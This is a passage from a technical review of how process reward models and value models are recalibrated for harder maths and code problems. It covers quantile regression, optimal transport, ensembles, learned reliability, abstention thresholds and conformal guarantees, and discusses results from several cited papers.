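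The size of the error varied widely between code benchmarks. For solvers with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, probes trained the same way had an ECE of 0.07 and 0.15 on MBPP but 0.47 and 0.58 on HumanEval. Li and colleagues also trained a separate language model to predict the solver's success from the question alone. For the 7-billion-parameter solver, its ECE was 0.07 on MBPP and 0.50 on HumanEval. The solver's pass rates on the two sets were 75 and 78 percent, so the base rate can't explain the difference. One possible cause is the form of the question, since HumanEval gives the beginning of a Python function and MBPP gives an English description.

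An experiment on PRMs could separate these causes:

1. Train two PRMs from the same base model on equal numbers of mathematics and code solutions, using the fraction of successful continuations as the label in both domains.
2. Have one solver write solutions to new problems in both domains, and choose problem sets on which it has the same success rate.
3. Score all the solutions with both PRMs, and compare the share of right solutions among those scored near 0.8 in each domain. With one such solution from each of 250 problems, each share would be accurate to about 5 percentage points.
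4. Repeat the comparison with bare programs, and with problem sets that have different success rates.

If the shares differ when the success rates differ but match in the third step, where the success rates are equal, correcting for the base rate should be enough. If the shares still differ in the third step, the same score is stronger evidence in one domain than in the other. The second outcome seems more likely, since high scores from Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge were weaker evidence on Python tasks than on MATH.

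## Recalibrating on harder problems

Recalibration adjusts a trained value model's scores to match the success rates in a set of labelled solutions. One reason to fit the adjustment on easier problems is that hard problems with known answers are scarce, and the AIME adds only 30 a year. However, a fixed curve that maps old scores to new ones doesn't transfer reliably from easier problems to harder ones. Methods that also use the problem and the solution as input lower scores on the AIME more successfully, but there is little evidence that the lowered scores distinguish one AIME question from another.

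### Four simple methods

The simplest methods compute a new score from the old score $\hat p$ alone. Let $z=\log(\hat p/(1-\hat p))$ be its log-odds, and let $\sigma$ be the function that converts log-odds back into a probability.

- Temperature scaling outputs $\sigma(z/T)$. The one fitted number, $T$, pulls all scores towards 0.5 if it is above 1 and pushes them away if it is below 1.
- Platt scaling outputs $\sigma(az+b)$. The second number, $b$, shifts all the scores up or down.
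- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never descends. Wherever a group of higher scores has a lower success rate than the group below it, the method merges the two groups and gives both their joint success rate.
- Histogram binning divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and replaces each score with the success rate of the labelled solutions in its interval.

Temperature scaling is the most limited because it can't move a score across 0.5. If a PRM gives 0.9 to a partial solution that succeeds one time in ten, no temperature can lower the score below 0.5.

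The other three can lower a score as far as needed to fit the labels, but they still map equal scores to the same probability. Suppose that 80 percent of MATH solutions scored 0.9 succeed, but only 15 percent of AIME solutions with that score do. A curve fitted on MATH turns 0.9 into 0.8 for both. A curve fitted on an equal mixture turns it into 0.475, which is too low for MATH and too high for AIME. More labels don't help, because the same score can come from either kind of problem.

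Park and colleagues fitted temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning on MATH problems. These methods often helped with weak solvers such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose success the PRM overestimates almost everywhere. On the AIME, they typically left the scores poorly calibrated.

### A new output layer for each solver

Park and colleagues' own method lets the correction depend on the text of the problem and the solution so far. They drew 500 questions from the MATH training set and measured success rates by sampling continuations, which takes 320,000 continuations per solver at ten steps per solution. Each solver writes its own continuations, so the correction must be fitted separately for each of the six solvers. Using the solver's own continuations addresses an error described by Qiao and colleagues, which comes from training a PRM on a different solver's continuations.

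The researchers then replaced the PRM's output layer with one that estimates the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability. Each output starts at the PRM's original score. Training changes the new layer and slightly adjusts every fourth layer below it.

The method, called quantile regression, minimises

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\beta\in\{0.1,\,0.5,\,0.9\}}\Big[\beta\max(0,\,\tilde p-\hat r_\beta)+(1-\beta)\max(0,\,\hat r_\beta-\tilde p)\Big],$$

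where $\tilde p$ is the measured success rate and $\hat r_\beta$ is the estimate for percentile $\beta$. For the 10th percentile, an estimate that is 0.2 too high costs 0.18, while one that is 0.2 too low costs only 0.02. The loss is therefore lowest when only about a tenth of the success rates fall below the estimate. The 50th percentile serves as the corrected score, and the 10th as a cautious lower estimate.

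The table shows the results on the AIME for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The average calibration error weights all bins equally.

| Solver | Accuracy per attempt | ECE, original | ECE, corrected | Average calibration error, original | Average calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
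| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

ECE falls sharply for every solver, from 0.51 to 0.07 for R1-Qwen-7B. Park and colleagues report that the three simple methods reduced calibration error less.

### Low scores for nearly everything

These solvers rarely succeed on the AIME, so a value model can get a low ECE there by scoring nearly everything low. A constant score of 0 would have an ECE equal to the average success rate, which is roughly the accuracy in the table. The corrected PRM is clearly better than this baseline only for R1-Qwen-7B, with an ECE of 0.07 compared with 0.14. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is worse, at 0.08 compared with about 0.03. For the other four solvers, the two ECEs differ by no more than 0.01.

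Judging by the Brier score, the correction for Llama-3.1-8B also seems to add nothing on the AIME. The corrected PRM scores 0.041, while always predicting the model's accuracy of 2.7 percent would give a better score of at most about 0.026. For R1-Qwen-7B, the corrected PRM scores 0.069, and always predicting 14.1 percent would score at most 0.121. The corrected PRM may therefore be better than the constant prediction, but these figures don't prove it, because the constant's score would reach 0.121 only if each partial solution either always succeeded or always failed.

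The average calibration error remains between 0.13 and 0.40 after the correction, so the few partial solutions that still get high scores often fail. Some of this error may be noise, since a bin with few scores gives a poor estimate of the success rate.

Still, the corrected PRM has an ECE below 0.1 on both MATH500, where R1-Qwen-7B succeeds on 76 percent of attempts, and the AIME, where it succeeds on 14 percent. A constant couldn't achieve this. The corrected PRM must give much lower scores on the AIME, even though its calibration data included no AIME questions. It has probably learned which features make MATH problems hard for the solver, and those features are also common in AIME questions.

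### From probabilities to sampling budgets

Park and colleagues use the corrected scores in their formula for how many solutions to sample. All $N$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, which must be at most $1-C$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$N\ge\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With $C=0.99$, a problem with a success probability of 0.14 requires 31 samples. If a value model estimates that probability as 0.95, the formula gives only 2 samples, which include at least one correct answer 26 percent of the time.

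In the experiments, the corrected PRM received only the question, and its 10th-percentile estimate set the number of samples, up to 64. The original PRM then selected the best solution. The table compares this method with a single attempt, best-of-64, and sample budgets set by the original PRM's scores.

| Solver and test | Single attempt | Best of 64 | Budget from original scores | Budget from corrected scores | Share of 64 samples used with corrected scores |
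|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 18.9% | 91% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 96% |

The original scores were so high that they cut the budget from 64 samples to about one on both tests, losing nearly all the gain from sampling. On MATH500, the corrected scores kept most of the gain with far fewer than 64 samples. They also assigned about four times as many samples to the hardest problems (level 5) as to the easiest (level 1).

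With the corrected scores, the six solvers each used between 91 and 100 percent of the budget on the AIME. This is appropriate for solvers that rarely succeed, but it is little evidence of whether the scores separate hard questions from those a solver can't answer. The rule uses all 64 samples whenever the estimated chance of success is below about 0.07, so a question with an estimated 6 percent chance gets the same budget as one with no chance.

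R1-Qwen-7B allows a sharper test because its average success rate is 14 percent, so some questions must have a success probability well above 0.07 and need fewer than 64 samples. With every question's success probability known, sampling would need at most 93 percent of the budget, regardless of how the successes were spread across questions. Sampling with the corrected scores used 96 percent, so the method saved almost nothing on the AIME. Some of the excess over 93 percent comes from the 10th-percentile estimate, which is meant to be cautious.

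The AIME accuracy figures are too noisy to show whether adaptive budgets help. With an adaptive budget that used nearly the same number of samples as best-of-64, R1-Qwen-7B scored 8.7 points lower and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 7.2 points higher. On 60 questions, these gaps are about five and four questions.

The benefit of the correction also depends on how extreme the original scores were. With the Math-Shepherd PRM's original scores, R1-Qwen-7B used 7.7 samples per AIME question, which raised its accuracy from 14.1 to 22.6 percent. Corrected scores raised accuracy to 27.6 percent but used about 54 samples per question.

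The formula also assumes that the selector can recognise a correct answer among the samples, which ReasonEval often can't. When it chose among 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 62.8 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for a single attempt. Better calibration can't fix this, because drawing more samples gives a poor selector more wrong answers to choose from.

One version of beam search keeps fewer partial solutions when their corrected scores are high. For Llama-3.1-8B on the AIME, it used 26 percent of the full search's budget, which suggests that it usually kept about two partial solutions out of eight. It keeps so few only if the second-best has a cautious estimate of at least 0.25. Yet the search solved just four of the 60 questions, so many of these estimates must have been too high. Llama-3.1-8B also had the largest average calibration error of the solvers after correction.

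### Predicting a whole distribution

Quantile regression estimates only the percentiles chosen before training, and because it fits them separately, the 10th percentile can come out above the 50th. In May 2026, Ma and colleagues proposed a method based on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving its contents as little as possible. On a number line, keeping the values in order minimizes the movement, so the lowest value moves to the lowest place and the next lowest to the next. The resulting map always rises, so a lower percentile can't come out above a higher one.

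The researchers trained two small networks to produce such a map. The networks also take the PRM's hidden state as input, so each partial solution gets its own map and distribution of possible success probabilities. The PRM doesn't change. The table shows the ECE on the AIME for two PRMs after fitting on MATH problems.

| Solver | Qwen PRM, original | Qwen PRM, optimal transport | Math-Shepherd, original | Math-Shepherd, optimal transport |
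|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Optimal transport reduces the Qwen PRM's error for every solver, but for five of the six the error is still at least 0.30, well above the error from a constant score of 0. With Math-Shepherd, optimal transport increases the error for four solvers.

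Ma and colleagues say their method depends on how well the original PRM ranks solutions, but this doesn't explain the results for Math-Shepherd. In Park and colleagues' experiments, best-of-64 selection with Math-Shepherd raised R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on the AIME from 14 to 30 percent, while selection with ReasonEval lowered it to zero. Yet optimal transport reduced ReasonEval's error on the AIME for five of the six solvers.

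A better explanation for the two reasoning models is that the correction moved their scores in the wrong direction. Math-Shepherd's scores for these models were mostly too low on MATH problems, so a correction fitted to those problems raises them. On the AIME, where success is rare, raising the scores makes the overestimates worse. For R1-Qwen-7B, the positive Brier score rose from 0.13 to 0.45.

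Ma and colleagues also tested a version of quantile regression, and its ECE for R1-Qwen-7B with the Qwen PRM was 0.43, far above the 0.07 that Park and colleagues report. Ma and colleagues fitted a single layer to fixed hidden states, whereas Park and colleagues also adjusted layers inside the PRM, which may be why their correction carries over to the AIME. However, the two papers also report different errors before correction, so the gap could have another cause.

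A full distribution is useful for setting budgets because it represents doubt about the success probability itself. Ma and colleagues take $M$ equally spaced percentiles $\hat p^{(1)},\dots,\hat p^{(M)}$ and choose the smallest $N$ for which

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[1-\left(1-\hat p^{(m)}\right)^N\right]\ge C.$$

Suppose a question's success probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.02. The average is 0.26, and the simple formula then gives 16 samples at $C=0.99$. But 16 samples contain a right answer only 64 percent of the time, because they usually all fail if the true probability is 0.02. Averaging the chance of failure over both possibilities gives 194 samples. In tests on MATH problems with the Qwen PRM, this rule brought R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B close to their best accuracy with about a tenth of the maximum budget.

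Qiao and colleagues lower scores without continuations from the new solver. They train several PRMs and give more weight to those with lower scores, multiplying each one's weight by $\exp(-r/\beta_2)$, where $r$ is its score. If three PRMs start with equal weights and give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the plain average is 0.67, and with $\beta_2=0.2$ the weighted average is 0.48. They report more accurate scores on problems with images. However, the weighted average can't fall below the lowest score, so this method can't correct an overestimate that all the PRMs share.

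### Correcting groups of answers separately

Multicalibration corrects scores within groups, and for code the groups were programming languages and levels of complexity. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) adds groups based on how the solver reasoned. Another language model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each chain of reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, corrects an earlier claim or treats several answers as plausible.

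Grouping answers by their reasoning can expose errors that cancel out within a topic. Among Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions, those with corrected scores between 0.7 and 0.8 seemed well calibrated: their scores averaged 0.76, and 75 percent were right. But only 50 percent were right when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, compared with 91 percent of the rest. Across four sets of exam and trivia questions, grouping answers by reasoning as well as topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15 percent compared with grouping by topic alone.

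Reasoning groups may also carry over to harder problems better than topics, since a solver can express doubt on any subject. Fedorova and colleagues tested this by fitting corrections on one question set and applying them to another. The table shows the Brier scores on PopQA, a trivia set on which Qwen3-8B is right only 21 percent of the time. Without correction, the Brier score is 0.382.

| Correction fitted on | Solver's accuracy there | Histogram binning | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both kinds of group |
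|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83% | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

Histogram binning fitted on MMLU, where most answers are right, makes the scores on PopQA worse than leaving them uncorrected. Reasoning groups fitted on MMLU improve them a great deal, but their Brier score of 0.245 is still worse than the 0.166 from always predicting 21 percent. The correction works better when the solver's accuracy on the fitting set is closer to its accuracy on PopQA. These are factual questions, and PopQA is hard because its facts are obscure, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for competition mathematics.

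Correcting scores group by group takes many labels. MMLU has 39 topic groups in this study, and estimating a separate success rate in ten score ranges for each group would take 7,800 labels at 20 per range. A developer needs fewer if the groups overlap or if they correct only the ranges with the largest errors, but is still unlikely to have thousands of labelled answers to new olympiad problems.

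### A hundred labels from the new problems

A simple curve can be enough if the developer fits it on the problems where it will be used. Agnihotri and Kapoor refitted the two parameters of their Platt curve on 100 labelled answers from each new domain. On short Python tasks, this lowered the average ECE over 20 random splits from 0.142 to 0.090, and it helped in 19 of the splits. On graduate-level science questions, the ECE fell from 0.088 to 0.075. For judging single steps of mathematics solutions, refitting on 100 labelled solutions lowered it from 0.073 to 0.011.

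They propose the same remedy for the hard MATH problems on which their judge was overconfident, but haven't tested it there. A hundred labeled answers would probably be enough to remove most of this overconfidence. The judge's scores were 11 percentage points too high on average, and 100 independent answers would measure the solver's accuracy with a standard error of about 4 points.

Using labels from the new domain only to estimate the solver's average accuracy can work better than a sophisticated correction fitted on another dataset. With a hundred PopQA labels, predicting that average for every answer would give an expected Brier score of about 0.168, which is better than any of the corrections fitted on MMLU or MMLU-Pro. However, a constant prediction can't help choose between answers.

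A hundred labels contain less information when they come from few questions. If ten AIME questions supply ten answers each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the sample contains only about as much information as 18 independent answers. If the solver is right 5 percent of the time, only about five of the 100 answers will be correct. Five correct answers are enough to lower the scores overall, but too few to establish how often the highest-scoring answers succeed.

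## Uncertainty estimates and abstention as warnings

Recalibration needs labelled answers from the new problems, and a developer may have none. Researchers have proposed several uncertainty estimates to show which scores to distrust, and these flag some bad scores. Most of them measure disagreement between scores, critiques or sampled solutions, so they miss errors shared by everything being compared. A system can also abstain, declining to answer when a score is too low or too uncertain, but with a threshold that keeps errors rare on easy problems, most of the answers it gives on hard ones can be wrong.

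### Two meanings of the same score

A score of 0.5 can mean that the value model's training data contained many similar partial solutions, half of which succeeded, or that it contained none. Only the second case involves epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data.

Song and colleagues separate the two with the law of total variance. Imagine $K$ value models that all fit the training data equally well. Let $p_k$ be the score from model $k$ and $\bar p$ the average score. Then

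$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1K\sum_{k}p_k(1-p_k)+\frac1K\sum_{k}(p_k-\bar p)^2 .$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about whether the solution succeeds. On the right, the first term is the part due to chance, and the second, the variance of the scores, is the epistemic part. If every model gives 0.5, the total is 0.25, all of it due to chance. If half of them give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic.

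The second term is based on the idea that training data constrain the scores only for solutions resembling the data. Models that fit the data equally well can therefore differ on unfamiliar solutions, but they may still agree. If all of them have learned that fluent solutions are usually right, they will all give 0.9 to a fluent but wrong solution to an olympiad problem, and the variance will be close to zero.

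### Variance under random dropout

Training many large PRMs takes a lot of compute, so Song and colleagues use Monte Carlo dropout instead. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's internal values, normally only during training. If it is left on during scoring, each pass uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different score. Song and colleagues start by scoring each step seven times, with 7 to 10 percent of the values switched off, and calculate the variance of the scores. On their hardware, about 18 such passes take as long as generating one new step.

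In their MATH example, the PRM scored a wrong step 0.85 with a variance of 0.032, and a right step 0.76 with a variance of 0.001. Subtracting one standard deviation (0.18 and 0.03, respectively) would lower the scores to 0.67 and 0.73, so the right step would rank higher.

That subtraction would not always help, because high variance doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low. In another of their examples, a correct step with unusual wording received a low score with high variance, and subtracting would lower the score further. Their search method instead runs extra scoring passes on uncertain steps that might compete with the best reliable one.

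The main test of variance as a warning varied the solver, not the difficulty of the problems. Song and colleagues took 50 questions from MATH500 and paired two PRMs, Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with two solvers, Llemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The variance was higher when a PRM scored solutions from a solver whose writing differed from the PRM's training data. This test doesn't establish whether the variance would also rise if a familiar solver got an olympiad problem wrong while writing in its usual style. Song and colleagues also report a strong correlation between high variance and low search accuracy, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only four pairs of PRM and solver.

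The variance also depends on how many values the developer switches off, so a given variance has no fixed meaning. Search worked best with about 10 percent of values switched off for the Qwen PRM and 7 percent for Math-Shepherd. A warning threshold that suits one PRM may therefore be wrong for another.

There is some indirect evidence from the AIME. The table compares the researchers' search method with and without an uncertainty estimate. Figures are percent accuracy, averaged over search budgets from 4 to 256 candidates.

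| Solver and PRM | MATH500, without | MATH500, with | AIME 2024, without | AIME 2024, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen PRM | 85.6 | 87.7 | 18.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-Shepherd | 80.4 | 84.7 | 21.5 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Math-Shepherd | 57.7 | 64.5 | 16.0 | 19.6 |

The AIME gains are about one or two questions out of 30. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the version without an uncertainty estimate scores each step once, while the full method averages several passes. Averaging alone might improve the scores even if the variance contained no warning. A fairer baseline would average the same number of passes and ignore the variance.

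### What the search guarantee assumes

Song and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using uncertainty. They compare the usual search, whose expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, with one that scores every candidate $h$ a total of $K_t$ times at step $t$ and picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$\bar R_t(h)+U_t,\qquad U_t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{K_t}},$$

where $\bar R_t(h)$ is the candidate's average score. If $K_t$ grows at least in proportion to $t$, the loss after $T$ steps grows no faster than $\varepsilon\sqrt{T\ln T}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of steps with an unfamiliar candidate. This is slower than growth in proportion to $T$.

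The bonus $U_t$ is the same for every candidate, so it never changes which one has the highest total. The search in the proof therefore picks the candidate with the highest average score, as it would without any uncertainty estimate.

The slower growth comes from a different assumption, that a candidate's score is unbiased, meaning that its average over many passes equals the candidate's true value. Random noise is then the only source of error, and enough passes will remove it. But PRMs systematically overestimate success on competition problems. Let $b(h)$ be the amount by which a candidate's long-run average score exceeds its true value, and write $\hat h$ for the chosen candidate and $h^*$ for the best one. The same steps of the proof then bound the loss at one step by

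$$2U_t+b(\hat h)-b(h^*).$$

More passes shrink the first term but not the other two. Suppose an unfamiliar candidate appears at one in every five steps, and the PRM overrates it by 0.1 more than it overrates the best candidate. The search can lose up to 0.02 per step on average, however many passes it makes, and the total loss again grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Even with unbiased scores, the guarantee is too loose to be useful for solutions of ordinary length. At the tenth step with ten passes per candidate, $2U_t$ is 1.36, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 1. Lowering it to 0.1 would take more than 1,800 passes per candidate.

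### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble uses several scorers instead of randomly varying one. Qiao and colleagues attach 20 small scoring networks, called heads, to one shared language model. Heads trained on the same labels tend to converge on the same function, so the researchers add the output of a different fixed random network to each one. The heads then start out different and stay somewhat different during training.

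The researchers set aside a fifth of the labelled data to train another small network, which estimates how far to trust each head on a given partial solution. If $K$ of $N$ continuations succeeded and a head's score was $r$, the ideal weight for that head is proportional to

$$\left[r^{K}(1-r)^{N-K}\right]^{1/\beta_1}.$$

For example, if 4 of 16 continuations succeeded and $\beta_1=1$, a head that predicted 0.25 gets about eight times the weight of one that predicted 0.5. Qiao and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.05, which raises that ratio to the twentieth power and gives the better head nearly all the weight. New problems have no success counts, so the network has to predict the weights from patterns it learned from earlier problems.

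Together with the shift of weight towards lower scores, this reduced the average ECE on four benchmarks of problems with images from 0.257 to 0.186, and from 0.226 to 0.158 with a different solver. These figures measure how accurate the combined score is, not whether the heads disagree most where that score is wrong.

Disagreement among the heads can be much smaller than their error. Suppose each head's error has a part shared by all heads, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and an individual part, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The heads then differ from one another by only about 0.05. Averaging 20 of them reduces the individual part to about 0.01, but the typical error of the average is still 0.20.

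Heads on a shared language model are especially likely to share errors. If the model's hidden state doesn't record that a proof skipped a case, no head can account for the omission. Separately trained PRMs would have less in common, but they would still share any fault in their labels, such as the inflation that hard labels cause.

A new solver also causes errors without making the heads disagree, because no head's input identifies which solver will finish the solution.

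### Learned reliability

A PRM can also learn to predict how reliable its own scores are. BetaPRM, which Li and colleagues introduced in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, outputs two numbers for each partial solution. The first, $\mu$, is the usual estimate of the success probability. The second, $\kappa$, is the concentration, and a higher value means more confidence in the estimate. Together they define a Beta distribution over possible success probabilities, with standard deviation

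$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}} .$$

For a score of 0.8, a concentration of 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.20 and a concentration of 63 gives 0.05.

For each partial solution, the training data record how many of 16 continuations succeeded. An ordinary PRM is trained on the fraction that succeeded, whereas BetaPRM is trained to assign high probability to the observed count. Its loss assumes that a success probability is drawn from the Beta distribution and that each of the 16 continuations then succeeds with that probability. A high concentration fits best when partial solutions that look alike to the model all succeed about 13 times in 16, and a low concentration fits best when some succeed all 16 times and others never do. An extra penalty, proportional to $\kappa\,|\mu-K/N|$, discourages confidence in scores that differ from the observed fraction.

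The concentration is therefore a prediction of the PRM's own error, learned from the training problems. The loss does not force it to be low on unfamiliar problems. A single linear layer computes it from the same hidden state that produces the score, so both may fail on the same problems.

Li and colleagues mostly tested whether this second number improves decisions. In best-of-16 selection on four mathematics benchmarks with images, BetaPRM beat a standard PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the language model they built the PRMs from. The gain ranged from 0 to 4 points on OlympiadBench, the hardest of the four, where the solver was right on only 9 percent of single attempts. The reported accuracies are consistent with testing on a subset of 150 problems, in which case 4 points would be six problems.

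The researchers also used the concentration to decide when to stop sampling:

1. The solver writes a few solutions, and BetaPRM gives each one a score and an average standard deviation.
2. Sampling stops if the best solution's score minus a margin is above every other solution's score plus a margin. The margins are proportional to the standard deviations.
3. Otherwise, the method takes a strong competitor, cuts it at the earliest step that looks bad or, failing that, at the most uncertain step, and has the solver continue from there.
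4. This repeats until the rule in the second step is satisfied or the solver has written 16 solutions.

The method used 17 to 34 percent fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions and was slightly more accurate on every benchmark. When Li and colleagues replaced BetaPRM with a standard PRM and used $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ as the uncertainty, accuracy was lower in all eight comparisons. This substitute depends only on the score and is largest at 0.5 and small near 0 and 1, so it cannot flag a confident mistake. However, the two PRMs also give different scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the concentration.

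When Qiao and colleagues retrained BetaPRM and compared it with a standard PRM, its best-of-16 accuracy was slightly higher (55.7 percent compared with 55.0), but its calibration was no better. BetaPRM's average ECE was 0.286, compared with 0.257 for the standard PRM. Both were worst calibrated on MathVision, where BetaPRM's ECE was 0.378 and the standard PRM's was 0.321. Results varied enough between training runs that BetaPRM may not really be worse calibrated, but there is no sign that learned reliability corrected the level of the scores.

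### Agreement among critiques and solutions

Some PRMs write a critique of a step before they give a verdict. A developer can sample several critiques of the same step and measure how much the verdicts vary. If a share $q$ of them are favourable, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

The entropy is 0.88 bits when seven of ten verdicts are favourable, close to the maximum of 1, and 0 when all ten are. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-Wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an entropy measure for generative process reward models, called CoT Entropy, and reports that it quantifies their uncertainty about mathematical steps better than existing methods do.

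Entropy is also zero when every critique misses the same mistake. Repeated sampling varies the wording and sometimes the line of argument, but the critiques all come from the same model. If that model hasn't learned a theorem's conditions, it will probably miss violations of them every time.

The solver's own answers can also provide a warning, without any PRM. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) describes two ways majority voting fails. The solver may keep reaching the same wrong answer, with no sign of a problem, or its answers may scatter over many values, which is a warning.

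One of Han and colleagues' remedies is to accept the most common answer if at least half the solutions give it, and otherwise to use the answer from the solution with the highest PRM score. They report that combining votes and PRM scores improves results on MATH and on GSM-Plus, a set of school-level problems. On harder sets, fewer problems will have an answer that reaches this threshold, so PRM scores will determine the answer more often. They also say that PRM scores are more likely to favor bad solutions on unfamiliar or especially difficult problems.

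Agreement is harder to define for code because programs have no short final answer to compare. Campos and colleagues tested EigenScore, which instead compares the solver's last hidden state for each program it writes for a problem. It measures how widely these states spread, using the log determinant of their covariance matrix. A small spread is supposed to mean that the solver can solve the problem.

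The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether at least half of a problem's programs pass their tests. Confidence is averaged over the same programs. The last column covers the LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java.

| Solver and signal | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | Three languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, EigenScore | 0.504 | 0.658 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.877 | 0.671 | 0.774 |
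| GPT-OSS, EigenScore | 0.660 | 0.518 | 0.586 |
| GPT-OSS, confidence | 0.698 | 0.678 | 0.623 |

EigenScore is near chance in three of the six cases and below confidence in all of them. It needs no training on labelled programs, so it has no fitted predictor that could fail on a new benchmark, but this helps little when its score is near 0.5 to begin with. It may do poorly because correct programs can use quite different algorithms and wrong ones can share a misreading of the problem.

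A simpler warning may be that the solver produces no program. Campos and colleagues had to exclude problems with too few non-empty attempts. Qwen3-Coder solved none of its 40 excluded problems, but GPT-OSS solved 47 of its 143, so this signal was much weaker for GPT-OSS.

### A fixed threshold on harder problems

Systems usually accept answers that score above a threshold and abstain on the rest. Suppose a scorer accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers at two base rates of right answers.

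| Base rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 40 | 5% |
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 67% |

The scorer separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both rows. To keep the error rate at 5 percent on the harder set while accepting 90 percent of right answers, it could accept at most 0.6 percent of wrong ones, 1/36 of the original share.

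The abstention rate can be a warning. In this example, the share of accepted answers drops from 76 to 27 percent, which a developer would notice without labels. But this works only if wrong answers don't become more convincing to the scorer. If the scorer accepts 80 percent of wrong answers on the hard set, it accepts 81 percent of all answers, more than the 76 percent on the easy set. The abstention rate would then not alarm a developer, although 89 percent of the accepted answers would be wrong.

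Something similar happens with code. A simple abstention rule that needs no training is to accept every program for which the solver's own verdict is "Yes" and abstain on the rest. The next table applies this rule to Campos and colleagues' results for Qwen3-Coder. The share of accepted programs that fail is calculated from the reported pass rates, acceptance rates and balanced accuracies. The last column shows what that share would be if only the pass rate had changed between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, or between Python and each of the other two languages.

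| Problems | Programs that pass | Programs accepted | Accepted programs that fail | Failure share from the pass rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 55% | 58% | 24% | |
| BigCodeBench | 40% | 72% | 54% | 37% |
| Python | 42% | 44% | 32% | |
| C++ | 24% | 33% | 61% | 52% |
| Java | 38% | 31% | 41% | 36% |

The solver abstains less often on BigCodeBench than on LiveCodeBench, although fewer programs pass there and it should abstain more. The lower pass rate explains less than half of the rise in accepted failures. The rest comes from the solver accepting 65 percent of failing programs on BigCodeBench, compared with 31 percent on LiveCodeBench. In C++, the lower pass rate explains about two thirds of the rise.

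When an abstention rule flags a program as doubtful, the system can still return it for a developer to test further. Incorrect programs that the rule accepts are more dangerous because they skip those extra tests.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. In a simple version, a developer sorts 99 wrong answers by score, sets the threshold at the 95th lowest, and accepts only answers that score above it. If a new wrong answer is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 answers is equally probable, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. Only the top five ranks are above the threshold, so the chance of accepting the new wrong answer is 5 percent.

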